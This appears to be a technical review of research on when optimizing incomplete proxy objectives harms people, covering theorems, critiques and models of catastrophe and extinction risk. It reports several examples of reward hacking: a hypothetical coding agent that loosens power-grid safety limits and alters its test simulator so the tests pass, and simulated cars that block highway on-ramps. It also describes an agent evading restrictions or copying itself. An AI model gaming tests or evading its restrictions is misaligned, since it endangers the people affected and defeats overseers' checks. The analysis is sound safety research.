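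The theorem is correct in both directions if B has to work whatever the other floors are. The forward direction still holds under this stricter reading because the number m in the shorter proof doesn't depend on them.

None of this affects the argument that incomplete objectives are dangerous, because that argument relies only on the forward direction, from compactness to low utility. The converse would matter for showing that some proxy is safe, but it wouldn't identify which one.

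### The reviewers' criticism

The NeurIPS reviewer who raised the possibility of nonlinear warps also restated Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results in plain prose, and in that form Theorem 2 was close to a tautology. In the reviewer's version, moving arbitrarily far can fail to lower utility without limit only if some way of moving arbitrarily far does not lower it without limit. The reviewer was torn about whether it was good or bad that the theorems reduced to such simple intuitions, and complained that the paper seemed more general than it was. A second reviewer thought it was obvious that one could construct examples in which the user loses a lot.

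The first complaint is largely fair, because the forward direction takes only a few lines once Theorem 1 is in place. The second reviewer's point is weaker, because a single bad example proves much less than a guarantee about every subset proxy. In the linear case, for example, it is easy to find a ruinous proxy, but there is always a harmless one too.

The first reviewer complained about how much the results depend on the strict-increase assumptions and on separability. The proof of Theorem 2, like that of Theorem 1, relies on the cost function and the proxy being strictly increasing, but it never uses the assumption that true utility is increasing.

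The reviewer called separability "an incredibly strong assumption" and wanted the formulas written out so that readers could see it, but mistakenly thought that many of the theorems depended on it. Only Proposition 1 assumes separability, and Theorem 2 holds even when attributes interact in complicated ways. The criticism applies more to using the theorem in practice, since Proposition 1 is the paper's only tool for checking whether the compactness condition holds. The meta-review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper repeated the concern that the conditions were "not very transparent", and judged that the authors could fix this.

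As a remedy, the reviewer proposed making utility linear and the cost function convex throughout, and adding a picture for each theorem. With a convex cost function, each attribute's marginal cost never falls as the attribute grows, and any mixture of two feasible states is also feasible. The authors planned to adopt the suggestion, and the reviewer raised their score from moderately below the acceptance bar to 7. But the theorems in the published version still use general functions for U and C.

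The simpler setting would have been easier to follow, but it would still have needed an extra condition that the cost curves upwards steeply enough. This is because a linear cost function is convex but never meets the compactness condition when utility is also linear. The two-attribute example, with utility x + y and cost 2ˣ + 2ʸ, is the kind the reviewer asked for. The recommender example would also have fitted the model, and met all three conditions of Proposition 1, if its cost had been the sum of s + eˢ over the four attributes instead of the sum of squares.

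## What if there is a limit to how bad things can get?

Theorem 2 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper compares worlds that each have a limit to how far true utility can fall, and the limit differs from world to world. According to the paper's abstract, optimizing an incomplete proxy indefinitely "leads to arbitrarily low overall utility", but this does not mean that utility keeps falling without end in a single world as an agent keeps running.

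The table uses the two-attribute example again. The agent maximizes happiness (x), whose floor stays at zero, and only the floor for beauty (y) changes.

| Floor for beauty | Final state | Final true utility | Lowest feasible utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 0 |
| −2 | (4.30, −2) | 2.30 | −2 |
| −10 | (4.32, −10) | −5.68 | −10 |
| −100 | (4.32, −100) | −95.68 | −100 |

Each row is a separate world. An agent in the top row ends at 4.25 however long it runs. The last column gives the utility of the worst feasible state, with both attributes at their floors. An agent with a subset proxy doesn't end up in this state if it has any resources to use, because it uses them to raise something the principal values.

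Theorem 2 fixes a utility level first and then gives a floor low enough for that level. No single finite floor works for every level, just as no number is larger than all the others even though every number has a larger one.

Right after the theorem, however, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the agent's states "will be unboundedly undesirable in the limit", whichever attributes the proxy mentions. The same sentence appears in *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, and the authors kept it when they added low floors as a second criterion. One NeurIPS reviewer summarized the result more carefully, writing that the agent performs arbitrarily poorly "if there is an arbitrarily poor area of the space", a condition that finite floors rule out.

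If beauty had no floor, optimizing the proxy would make true utility arbitrarily low. Happiness would approach 4.32 without reaching it, while beauty would fall forever. Once beauty reached −10, the agent could gain only 0.00007 more units of happiness, but it would keep lowering beauty to gain them, and true utility would fall without limit. The proof of Theorem 2 carries over to this case, but in the model, every attribute has a finite floor.

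Whether an attribute has a floor can depend on how we measure it. Let X = 2ˣ and Y = 2ʸ be the amounts of budget that happiness and beauty use. The constraint is then X + Y ≤ 20, and true utility is log₂X + log₂Y. If beauty has a floor of 0, at least 1 of the 20 units always goes to it. With a floor of −10, that minimum is about a thousandth of a unit, and with no floor, the agent can bring beauty's share as close to zero as it likes. The difference between a true utility of 4.25 and one of −95.68 therefore comes entirely from the last of the 20 units.

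The worst case depends on how bad things are for the principal when the attribute is at its minimum. Knowing that a forest can't have an area below zero is not very informative, because one principal might find the loss of the last trees a little sad, while another might find it worse than any earlier loss.

### Neth's objections to the compactness condition

Neth objects that the compactness condition is too weak to explain why proxies fail. The condition holds in the two-attribute example, but if both floors are zero and the principal starts at (2, 2), maximizing the proxy raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. Neth credits the lower bound with preventing a loss in this case.

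This is a counterexample to a figure caption in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, which states as proven that using one fixed proxy "reliably leads to the human actor losing utility, compared to the initial state". The starting state (2, 2) is not unusual, since the principal gains from any starting state with a true utility below 4.25. These states make up about 58% of the feasible region by area, though the percentage depends on the units and is only a rough guide. The margin is thin, and if the floor for beauty were just below −0.26, a principal who started at (2, 2) would end up worse off. The compactness condition ignores floors, so it doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

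Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. Suppose true utility never falls below some number m, and take m as the utility level in the condition. The set in the condition then contains every state that satisfies the resource constraint. The condition ignores floors on the attributes, so we can start from any of these states and lower an attribute forever without leaving the set. The set is therefore unbounded, and the condition fails.

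He finds this implausible, since proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. His example replaces x + y with the sigmoid function

σ(x + y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x + y))),

which squeezes every value into the range between 0 and 1. It ranks states in the same order as x + y, so the best feasible state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the agent still ends at (4.25, 0). True utility falls from 0.9987 to 0.9859, or to 0.0034 if the floor for beauty is −10. The proxy fails just as it did before, but the compactness condition no longer holds.

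There are also independent reasons to want utility to be bounded. Neth cites *Infinite Prospects* (2021), in which Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs discuss the problems unbounded utilities cause for choices under uncertainty. Cross and colleagues describe one such problem. If value has no upper limit, an agent can keep raising its expected value while making a good outcome less and less likely. For example, a 1-in-n chance of an outcome worth n² has an expected value of n, so as n grows, the expected value rises while the chance of getting anything shrinks to zero. Cross and colleagues, whose results all concern bounded values, prove that this can't happen when values are bounded, because expected value then approaches its maximum exactly when the agent becomes almost certain to get close to that maximum.

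A small change to the condition accommodates the sigmoid example. The proof of Theorem 2 deals with one utility level at a time, so the condition only has to cover levels that some state has. The new condition is that, for every state r, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least as good as r form a bounded set. The same proof then shows that, for every state r, a low enough floor makes the agent end up in a state worse than r. The new condition is equivalent to the original when utility is unbounded below, and it also holds for the sigmoid.

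The change doesn't help where the harm is limited. In the earlier example with logarithms, an agent that maximizes x lowers true utility from its peak of 4.80 towards a limit of 3.04. Both the original condition and the restated one fail here, but a principal who starts near the peak still loses utility. This example illustrates Neth's point better than his own does.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

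Neth sets out the case against proxies as a short argument. Maximizing a proxy drives all unmentioned attributes to their floors, this is bad, and so maximizing a proxy is bad. Theorem 1 establishes the first premise. He treats the compactness condition as an attempt to support the second premise and proposes two other conditions to do the job:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor.
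- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned attribute is above its floor in the starting state, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state.

Both conditions account for the floors. By Theorem 1, the agent ends in a state where every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. Under Minimal Balance, no best feasible state is like that, so the agent can't end in one. Under Actual Balance, every feasible state like that is worse than the start, so the agent ends in a worse state than it started in. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance, because a best feasible state is at least as good as the start and so can't have every unmentioned attribute at its floor.

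In the two-attribute example with floors at zero, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance depends on the starting state. The best feasible state without any beauty has a true utility of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where it is 4. This matches the effect of optimizing the proxy, which lowers true utility from (3, 3) but raises it from (2, 2). Replacing x + y with the sigmoid doesn't change where the conditions hold or which starting state loses utility.

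The conditions also differ in how much they depend on the exact utility numbers. Decision theorists usually treat utility like temperature, where the zero point and the size of a degree are arbitrary. Changing these means multiplying utility by a positive number and adding a constant, and Neth proves that the compactness condition still holds afterward. But it can fail after other changes that keep states in the same order, as the sigmoid shows. Actual Balance still holds after any change that preserves the order, because it depends only on whether some states are worse than the start. Minimal Balance still holds even if the order changes, provided the best feasible states stay the same.

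Neth counts this in favour of his conditions, since people can accept them without believing that value has a precise numerical measure. This is a real advantage over Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's original compactness condition, but a much smaller one over the restated version, which also depends only on how states are ranked.

Neth defends Minimal Balance heuristically, by analogy with bargaining. In the analogy, the attributes are people negotiating over a fixed pot of resources, and true utility picks out the best deal for all of them. The proxy represents only some of these people. Minimal Balance then requires that the best deal give something to at least one person the proxy doesn't represent. Neth thinks this requirement fits standard theories of bargaining, such as the one John Nash published in 1950.

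But the analogy works better for some utility functions than for others. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, so every party gains something whenever all of them can. It would split 5 units equally between x and y. A principal with true utility x + 2y would give all 5 units to y, so optimizing the proxy y is perfectly safe for that principal. Bargaining theory therefore supports Minimal Balance for principals who value attributes roughly as Nash's solution does, and whether people do is the question at issue.

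Neth also describes Minimal Balance as an ideal of a "well-rounded world", and he defends Actual Balance by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. He refers to Chesterton's Fence, the principle that one shouldn't remove a fence before finding out why someone put it up. For a university department that counts papers, he accepts that a slight drop in each paper's significance might be worth accepting in exchange for many more papers, but he doubts that any number of papers could make up for losing all significance.

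This defence is most convincing when the principal has the least to gain from an agent. At (3, 3) the principal already uses 16 of the 20 units of budget, and even a perfect agent could add only 0.64 to true utility. At (2, 2) the principal uses 8 units, and Actual Balance fails. People often bring in a powerful optimizer because they think their situation is more like (2, 2).

### Proxy loss

Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility of the agent's final state. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the final state. Minimal Balance guarantees that ideal proxy loss is positive, and Actual Balance guarantees that actual proxy loss is positive. In the two-attribute example with floors at zero, the highest feasible utility is 6.64 and the final utility is 4.25.

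| Start | True utility at start | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

A negative loss means the principal gains. The principal who starts at (2, 2) does better with an agent that optimizes the proxy than with no agent, but much worse than with an agent that maximizes true utility.

Neth uses ideal loss to decide when it is worth finding a better objective. Suppose working out the true utility function and maximizing it uses up c units of utility. This beats maximizing the proxy if c is below the ideal loss, which is 2.40 here. But the comparison leaves out the option of doing nothing. If c is 2, a principal at (3, 3) gets a net 4.64 by maximizing true utility, 4.25 by maximizing the proxy and 6 by doing nothing. Maximizing true utility beats doing nothing only if c is below 0.64, the difference between the ideal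 and actual losses. At (2, 2), doing nothing is the worst of the three unless c is above 2.64, so Neth's threshold of 2.40 gives the right answer there.

These measures depend on more features of the utility numbers than the two Balance conditions do. At (3, 3), the actual loss is 73% of the ideal loss when true utility is x + y, but 91% when it is the sigmoid of x + y. Only the sign of each loss stays the same under every rescaling that preserves the order of states. Several final states may also maximize the proxy equally well, in which case Neth suggests using the one with the lowest true utility.

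### How much Actual Balance assumes

With one mentioned attribute, x, and one unmentioned attribute, y, assuming Actual Balance means assuming the whole conclusion, that the agent's final state is worse than the start. The condition is that every feasible state with y at its floor is worse than the start. The best of these states is the one with the most x, which is where the agent ends, so all of them are worse than the start if and only if the final state is. Similarly, whenever the proxy mentions only one attribute, Minimal Balance holds if and only if the agent's final state is not the best feasible one.

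With more attributes, Actual Balance can be stronger than the conclusion requires. In the recommender example, the designers start at (1, 1, 7, 7) with a true utility of 16, and the system lowers it to 14.14 by cutting diversity and well-being to zero. Actual Balance still fails, because if only diversity were zero, the other three attributes could share the budget and reach 5.77 each, for a total of 17.32, which is better than the start. The same is true of well-being.

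A weaker condition covers this case, requiring only that every feasible state with *all* the unmentioned attributes at their floors be worse than the starting state. This guarantees a loss because Theorem 1 puts all of those attributes at their floors. In the recommender example, the best such state has a utility of 14.14, which is below the starting state's, so the weaker condition holds. Neth informally describes Actual Balance as the condition that minimizing everything the proxy leaves out makes things worse, which is closer to the weaker condition than his formal definition is.

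An argument can depend mostly on one premise and still be valid. With either version, a principal only has to judge whether any feasible world without certain things could be as good as the present one. They don't have to know the proxy's exact formula, the agent's route, or most of the true utility function. They can then use Theorem 1 to turn that judgement into a prediction about every proxy that omits those things, but the theorem can't help if they have no idea what the proxy omits.

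The judgement also becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable, because "any feasible world" covers everything the agent could achieve. If the budget in the two-attribute example were 100 instead of 20, the agent would end at (6.63, 0), and a principal who started at (3, 3) would gain 0.63 rather than lose 1.75. Ideal loss would rise from 2.40 to 4.66. With a larger budget, the principal misses out on more but is less likely to regret having used the agent.

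This depends on the plain sum x + y, in which enough happiness can make up for any lack of beauty. With U = −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, every state with y at zero has a utility below −1, however large x is, while (3, 3) has a utility of about −0.10. Actual Balance then holds at (3, 3) for any budget. The condition is most likely to hold where the measured goods eventually add so little that no amount of them can replace what the proxy leaves out. Neth's department is a plausible case. But the condition is an assumption about what people value, and neither theorem is evidence for it.

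### Other definitions of catastrophe

Cross and colleagues cite Neth's paper for its remarks about other kinds of proxy, but they don't take up his Balance conditions. Their definition of harm doesn't require utility to be unbounded. They call an objective *η-catastrophic* if optimizing it ever more strongly brings the expected true value to η or lower in the limit, for every starting distribution and every optimizer that fits their definition. If η is the lowest value that any possible state of the world can have or approach, they call the objective simply *catastrophic*.

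By this definition, the proxy x in the two-attribute example is 4.25-catastrophic when the floors are zero. It is not catastrophic outright, because (0, 0) would be worse. The gap between the best attainable value and 4.25 is 2.40, the same as Neth's ideal proxy loss. This gap is the minimum regret, not the maximum as Cross and colleagues describe it, because η is an upper bound on the principal's final utility.

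Whether an objective counts as catastrophic depends on which outcomes are possible. In an example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two railway switches. People value letting both trains go straight on at 0.9, a shorter delay to one train at 0.7, a longer delay at 0.4, and a crash at 0. An objective that leads to the crash is catastrophic. If the crash were impossible, an objective that led to the longer delay would count as catastrophic, because 0.4 would be the worst available outcome.

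*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead defines catastrophe relative to the status quo. In its model, true reward always lies between −1 and 1. The *contemporary value* is the best expected reward from a way of acting chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences, which the paper interprets as the designer's position before deploying any AI. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward from competently maximizing an objective chosen without that information. A catastrophe is performance below a threshold somewhere between the two values.

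The primordial value can be much lower than the contemporary value because an arbitrary objective does more damage when a more capable agent pursues it. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably just fall over, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. Marklund and colleagues also give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid, with a proxy based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This risks a catastrophic blackout, and the example holds even if there is a limit to the harm.

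Like Actual Balance, this definition makes the present the point of comparison, but the threshold can be well below the contemporary value, so a small loss need not count. Marklund and colleagues also avoid having to assume that the agent's final state is bad. They prove that an objective that keeps a fully capable agent above the threshold must contain at least

D ÷ p

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. D is a standard measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of how far the threshold is above the primordial value, after a small allowance for variance. If the threshold is 0.5, the primordial value with its allowance is 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.33 bits and the objective needs at least 2.3 million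 bits.

That is less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive. They estimate that specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of them. For D to be that large, the primordial value would have to be extremely close to zero. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a nearly identical one. In a second version of the theorem, the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups.

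## What if attributes do not compete for the same resources?

Both theorems rely on a cost function that strictly increases in every attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that this "forces an agent to make tradeoffs between these attributes". But lowering one thing people value doesn't always free resources for the others.

### Separate budgets

Suppose x and y draw on separate resources, so each can be at most 5 regardless of the other. True utility is x + y and the proxy is x. We can still write the constraint as a single cost function, C = max(x, y) − 5, but this function isn't strictly increasing. At (5, 3), lowering y to 2 leaves C at zero because C depends only on x there. Lowering y therefore frees no resources for increasing x, so the exchange argument fails.

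The agent ends with x at 5 and y anywhere between its floor and 5. Maximizing the proxy doesn't require the agent to lower y or to preserve it. If y starts at 5 and the agent never changes it, the principal gets the best possible result, a true utility of 10. But the agent can take any route in this model, and one that lowers y to its floor along the way maximizes the proxy just as well. An indifferent agent will leave y wherever is most convenient, which could be bad for the principal without being the worst case.

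The budgets also have to be completely separate. Suppose they are slightly linked, so that x + 0.001y can be at most 5, and y must stay between −100 and 5. The agent now lowers y from 5 to −100 so that it can raise x from 4.995 to 5.1, and true utility falls from 9.995 to −94.9. If the link has the opposite sign, so that x − 0.001y can be at most 5, raising y lets the agent raise x slightly. The agent then raises y to 5, and true utility reaches its maximum of 10.005.

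For an agent that maximizes exactly, the direction of a tiny link between budgets therefore determines whether the outcome is the best one or a terrible one. Separate budgets are a fragile reason for optimism because people can usually exchange one resource for another, even if only at a bad rate.

### Actions that raise several attributes at once

An agent can have a reason to raise an attribute that its proxy omits if the same action also raises one that the proxy includes. Economists call this joint production. For example, a farmer who keeps sheep for wool also gets meat.

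Suppose true utility is x + y, where both attributes start at zero, and the agent has 10 units of effort to divide between two actions. Each unit put into action A raises x by 1 and y by 0.8, while each unit put into action B raises only y, by 1. If the proxy is x, the agent puts all its effort into A and reaches x = 10 and y = 8, for a true utility of 18. This is also the highest true utility possible, because each unit of effort adds 1.8 through A and only 1 through B.

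The exchange argument requires the agent to lower y without lowering x. At (10, 8), the agent can lower y only by doing less of A, which also lowers x. Even if it could discard y without effort, it would gain nothing. The least effort that produces at least a given x and y is the larger of x and 0.2x + y. When y is at most 0.8x, as it is at (10, 8), this equals x, so lowering y saves no effort.

The proxy would not be perfect for every principal. A principal who valued a unit of y more than five units of x would prefer the agent to use B. But their loss would be limited, because 8 units of y is 80% of the most the agent could produce.

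The proxy is safe because the best action for raising x is also a good way to raise y. This does not require x and y to be positively correlated. If the agent always uses all its effort on A and B, the possible states run from (0, 10) to (10, 8), and more x always means less y.

Now suppose the agent discovers action C, which raises x by 1.1 and lowers y by 2 per unit of effort. If the floor for y is −20 or lower, the agent puts all its effort into C and ends at (11, −20), where true utility is −9. The proxy is 10% higher than before, and true utility is 27 lower.

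With a low enough floor, the agent would use C even if each unit lowered y by 2,000, but it would never use C if each unit raised x by only 0.99. A larger budget alone would not have caused the problem, since an agent with 1,000 units of effort and only A and B would end at (1000, 800).

### When does rewarding a score encourage the right effort?

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) studied the general case of joint production. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and each action can raise several measured features. An evaluator sees the features but not the effort.

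Their main example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. The student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each grade, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If both count equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying earns only 3, so the student spends all their time studying, even though the teacher never measures learning.

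Now suppose cheating and copying become easier, and an hour of either is worth 5 points. The student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same scores, and have 12 minutes left to raise them further. No grading scheme that rewards higher scores can get the student to study at all. In this example, that is true whenever an hour of either is worth more than 4 points.

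Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a suitable scheme exists exactly when the agent cannot gain from such a substitution. They also prove that if any scheme works, a weighted sum of the scores works too. The right weights can depend on how much effort the agent has and how quickly returns diminish, but neither affects whether such weights exist. In this model, every scheme can start to fail if the agent gets better ways to cheat, but not merely because it has more effort available.

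*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) uses a similar model, with a matrix that records how much each action changes each feature. Some features may be impossible to change independently. In their example, car insurers charge less to drivers who have taken a driving course, and a driver who takes the course just for the discount may still become safer. But Shavit and colleagues also warn that an action can improve a visible feature without improving the hidden one that usually goes with it.

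Their agents face rising costs, where using a units of an action costs a²/2, so they spread their effort across actions instead of putting it all into the best one. If such an agent can take actions A, B and C and is scored on x, it uses 1 unit of A, none of B and 1.1 units of C. This raises x by 2.21 and lowers y by 1.4, so true utility rises by 0.81, compared with 1.8 if C were unavailable. The principal still gains because the agent keeps using A. The fall from 18 to −9 in the earlier example therefore depends partly on constant returns, which led the agent to give up A entirely for a 10% improvement in its score.

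*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this to networks of features that affect each other. It compares four scoring rules that give no weight to the desirable features, because the evaluator can't observe them directly. Agents still put significant effort into those features, since each one improves several features that do count. They put a smaller share of their effort into them when they are less certain about the scoring rule. These are calculations about ideal agents, so they show that neglected attributes can rise under optimization, but not how often this happens.

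### Does greater capability separate the things people value?

Joint production suggests a reason not to expect AI systems to destroy everything their objectives leave out. Many of the things people value tend to rise and fall together across the states that are easy to reach, so it is hard to raise one without another, and harder to raise two without a third. A proxy that covers more attributes therefore leaves an agent fewer ways to sacrifice the rest.

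Separating x from y takes an action like C, which a weak agent may not know about or be able to carry out. So for each level of capability, there is a margin of error within which a proxy is almost as good as true utility, and this margin shrinks as agents become more capable.

Safety then depends on whether *value learning*, the methods by which AI systems learn what people want from their feedback or behaviour, keeps up with capability. If value learning makes proxies accurate fast enough, they stay within the shrinking margin. If it doesn't, for instance because people can't tell whether an agent has done a task well, capable agents will eventually find actions that improve what the proxy covers without improving what it leaves out.

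To calculate the margin in the joint production example, suppose the proxy is x + wy, where w is the proxy's weight on y and the principal's own weight is 1. Let g be how much a unit of C raises x. The agent prefers A to C if 1 + 0.8w is greater than g − 2w, that is, if w is greater than (g − 1) ÷ 2.8.

| Increase in x per unit of C | Weight on y needed for the agent to prefer A | True utility if the agent uses C |
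|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.04 | −9 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 10 |
| 3.8 | 1.00 | 18 |

When C is only slightly better than A at raising x, a proxy with 4% of the correct weight on y is good enough. As C improves, the weight has to be more accurate, which fits the idea of a shrinking margin. But a wrong weight also does less harm as C improves, and at 3.8 the principal is indifferent between the two actions. Leaving y out therefore does the most harm when C is barely better than A at raising x. This pattern depends on the side effect staying at −2, and a more capable agent might also find actions with much worse side effects.

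Some experiments fit the idea that capability separates attributes. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes agents of different sizes that learned from the same flawed reward. As size increased, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell, with sudden shifts that the paper calls phase transitions. We would expect such shifts if larger agents could carry out an action like C and smaller ones could not. The experiments also varied other capabilities, such as how precisely an agent could act. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern within a single training run. Early on, a high proxy reward reflects real quality, but strong optimization pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and the scores of these outputs depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

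In the traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues used, for example, the self-driving cars maximized average speed by blocking the on-ramps to a highway. Traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stopped. The penalty for commuting time was about 25 times as large as when the self-driving cars followed the model of human driving. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation between speed and short commutes in ordinary traffic contained almost no information about what would happen if cars did.

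Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a theorem that makes the idea of easily reached states more precise. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under ordinary behaviour, and let D be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new behaviour departs from the ordinary kind. The true reward is guaranteed to improve if the proxy rises by more than

√((1 − r²) × D)

standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.9. If an agent spends all its time in a kind of situation that makes up half of ordinary behaviour, and otherwise acts as usual, D is 1 and the proxy has to rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations. If the situation makes up only 1% of ordinary behaviour, D is 99 and the proxy has to rise by more than 4.3. For behaviour that never ordinarily occurs, the theorem offers no guarantee at all, however strong the correlation.

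But a more capable agent doesn't always improve one attribute at the expense of another. Suppose an agent chooses among many actions whose effects on x and y follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with a correlation of 0.5. On average, the best of 1,000 actions for x is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for x and 1.6 above the mean for y. With a million actions, the averages are about 4.9 and 2.4, so searching through more actions for a higher x also raises y. The search becomes harmful if the most extreme actions are of a different kind from the rest, as blocking a ramp is different from ordinary driving.

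### Does the model assume its own conclusion?

One critic objects that the model's setting guarantees its result, because trade-offs are unavoidable if cost strictly increases in every attribute. The critic would have preferred to start with a realistic setting and then test whether incomplete proxies cause problems there. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper similarly thought the setting was not particularly natural and too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem.

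Another reviewer objected in 2020 that the model implicitly assumes an AI system capable of arbitrary tasks, and that such systems might arguably never exist. The objection is weaker now that AI agents can do many kinds of work, but an agent that can attempt almost any task can't necessarily change every valued attribute independently.

The first objection is logically correct, because the theorems assume that trade-offs are unavoidable and provide no evidence that they are. But even if people can often improve two things at once, this may stop being possible once an agent has used up the easy improvements. In the example with A and B, the agent can raise x and y together until it runs out of effort, and after that it can raise x only by giving up some y. The theorem's assumption fails here because it requires this trade-off to continue down to the floor, but the trade-off stops at 8.

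One could argue instead that the harmless cases are the exceptions. A proxy stays safe only if the best ways to raise it are also good for everything it omits, and there are many more ways for this condition to fail than to hold. Anyone who expects a proxy to be safe would then have to show why.

This argument works only if there is a reason to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, and often they aren't. Teachers deliberately write tests that studying helps with, so scores and learning are linked by design. But teachers design tests with familiar kinds of cheating in mind, and the link may not hold for a new kind of action. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that can do things nobody anticipated.

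Neth considers whether an agent's lack of control might prevent proxy failure, because other forces could keep the attributes the proxy omits from reaching their floors. He thinks it would be unwise to rely on this, since outside changes could just as easily make a good proxy worse. Outside changes would always help only if there were a kind of "pre-established harmony".

### What would a model of extinction risk need to include?

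The assumption that attributes compete for the same resources matters most in arguments that misspecified goals could cause human extinction. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to extinction. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but asks what a formal model must contain to help evaluate the argument for it.

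They explain their method with an analogy about a rocket. Suppose Bob tells Alice that her rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle their disagreement, however accurate it is in other ways. Similarly, each step in the argument for extinction requires a model to have a certain feature.

The argument has four steps. People will specify their values imperfectly. A misspecified goal will give an agent reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources. Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and surroundings. And a sufficiently powerful agent would get around any restrictions on its actions. From these steps, Kovarik and colleagues derive four conditions:

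- The things people care about, such as happiness or being alive, must not be basic elements of the model. A model in which the agent chooses between buttons labelled "help" and "harm" would be useless.
- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle virtually any part of the environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- There must be at least one way around restrictions. The environment could contain other agents or powerful processes that respond flexibly to what the agent does, let the agent copy itself, implement all restrictions as physical parts of the world, or behave in ways that the designer didn't know about.

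They add that whoever builds or chooses the model must mainly aim to represent the real phenomenon with reasonable accuracy. For a rigorous theoretical argument, experts must also be able to find near-optimal strategies and prove them near-optimal.

Kovarik and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model but don't check it against these conditions. It fails the first because its states list only the things people value. It meets the second only by assuming that the agent can lower every attribute and always gains resources by doing so, without including a physical process that would explain why. Whether it meets the third depends on whether an attribute's floor is read as extinction. It fails the fourth because the agent is the only source of change, cannot copy itself, and cannot alter or evade its resource constraint, and because nothing unexpected happens. The model does allow rigorous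 proofs, including those of the two theorems.

The theorems assume the second step of the argument for extinction, that almost everything is worth dismantling for resources, so we can't use them to judge whether that argument is sound. We can still use them for the more modest question of when incomplete objectives do harm, which doesn't require most of these conditions.

A better model may be hard to find. Kovarik and colleagues note that each condition makes a model more complicated, so one that meets them all might be impossible to solve. The real world meets every condition except solvability, but testing the hypothesis there might require building the dangerous system. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk, if it exists. They also suggest dividing the problem into smaller questions that could be studied with simpler models. One such question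 is whether a capable agent would gain anything by sacrificing what its objective omits. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model is better suited to this question than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, because its trade-offs follow from the actions available to the agent.

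## Would a proxy that mentions every attribute be safe?

Suppose designers list everything they value and give the agent an objective that rises with every item on the list. The exchange argument behind Theorem 1 then fails, because lowering any attribute lowers the proxy. But the designers may still get the weights wrong. Cross and colleagues study proxies with this flaw, which Neth leaves aside.

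They give the example of an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its objective includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. The people want nothing else, so the objective leaves nothing out. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but lower satisfaction. For some objectives that increase with both attributes, the agent does best by serving as many meals as it can and sacrificing satisfaction completely.

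### Optimizers and tradeoff proxies

Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train an agent, make sure that its values meet some test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimize the world. They define an *optimizer* as a rule that takes a target function, a starting probability distribution over states and a number k for optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. It has to meet three requirements:

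- When k is zero, the distribution stays as it was.
- As k grows, the expected value of the target never falls.
- As k goes to infinity, both the value the agent reaches and its expected value approach the highest value that any state allows.

One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g is the target, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Another is an optimizer that moves directly to a best state.

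An objective counts as η-catastrophic only if every such optimizer eventually brings expected true value to η or lower. So if two states tie for best under an objective and people would be happy with one of them, the objective isn't η-catastrophic, because some optimizer picks that state.

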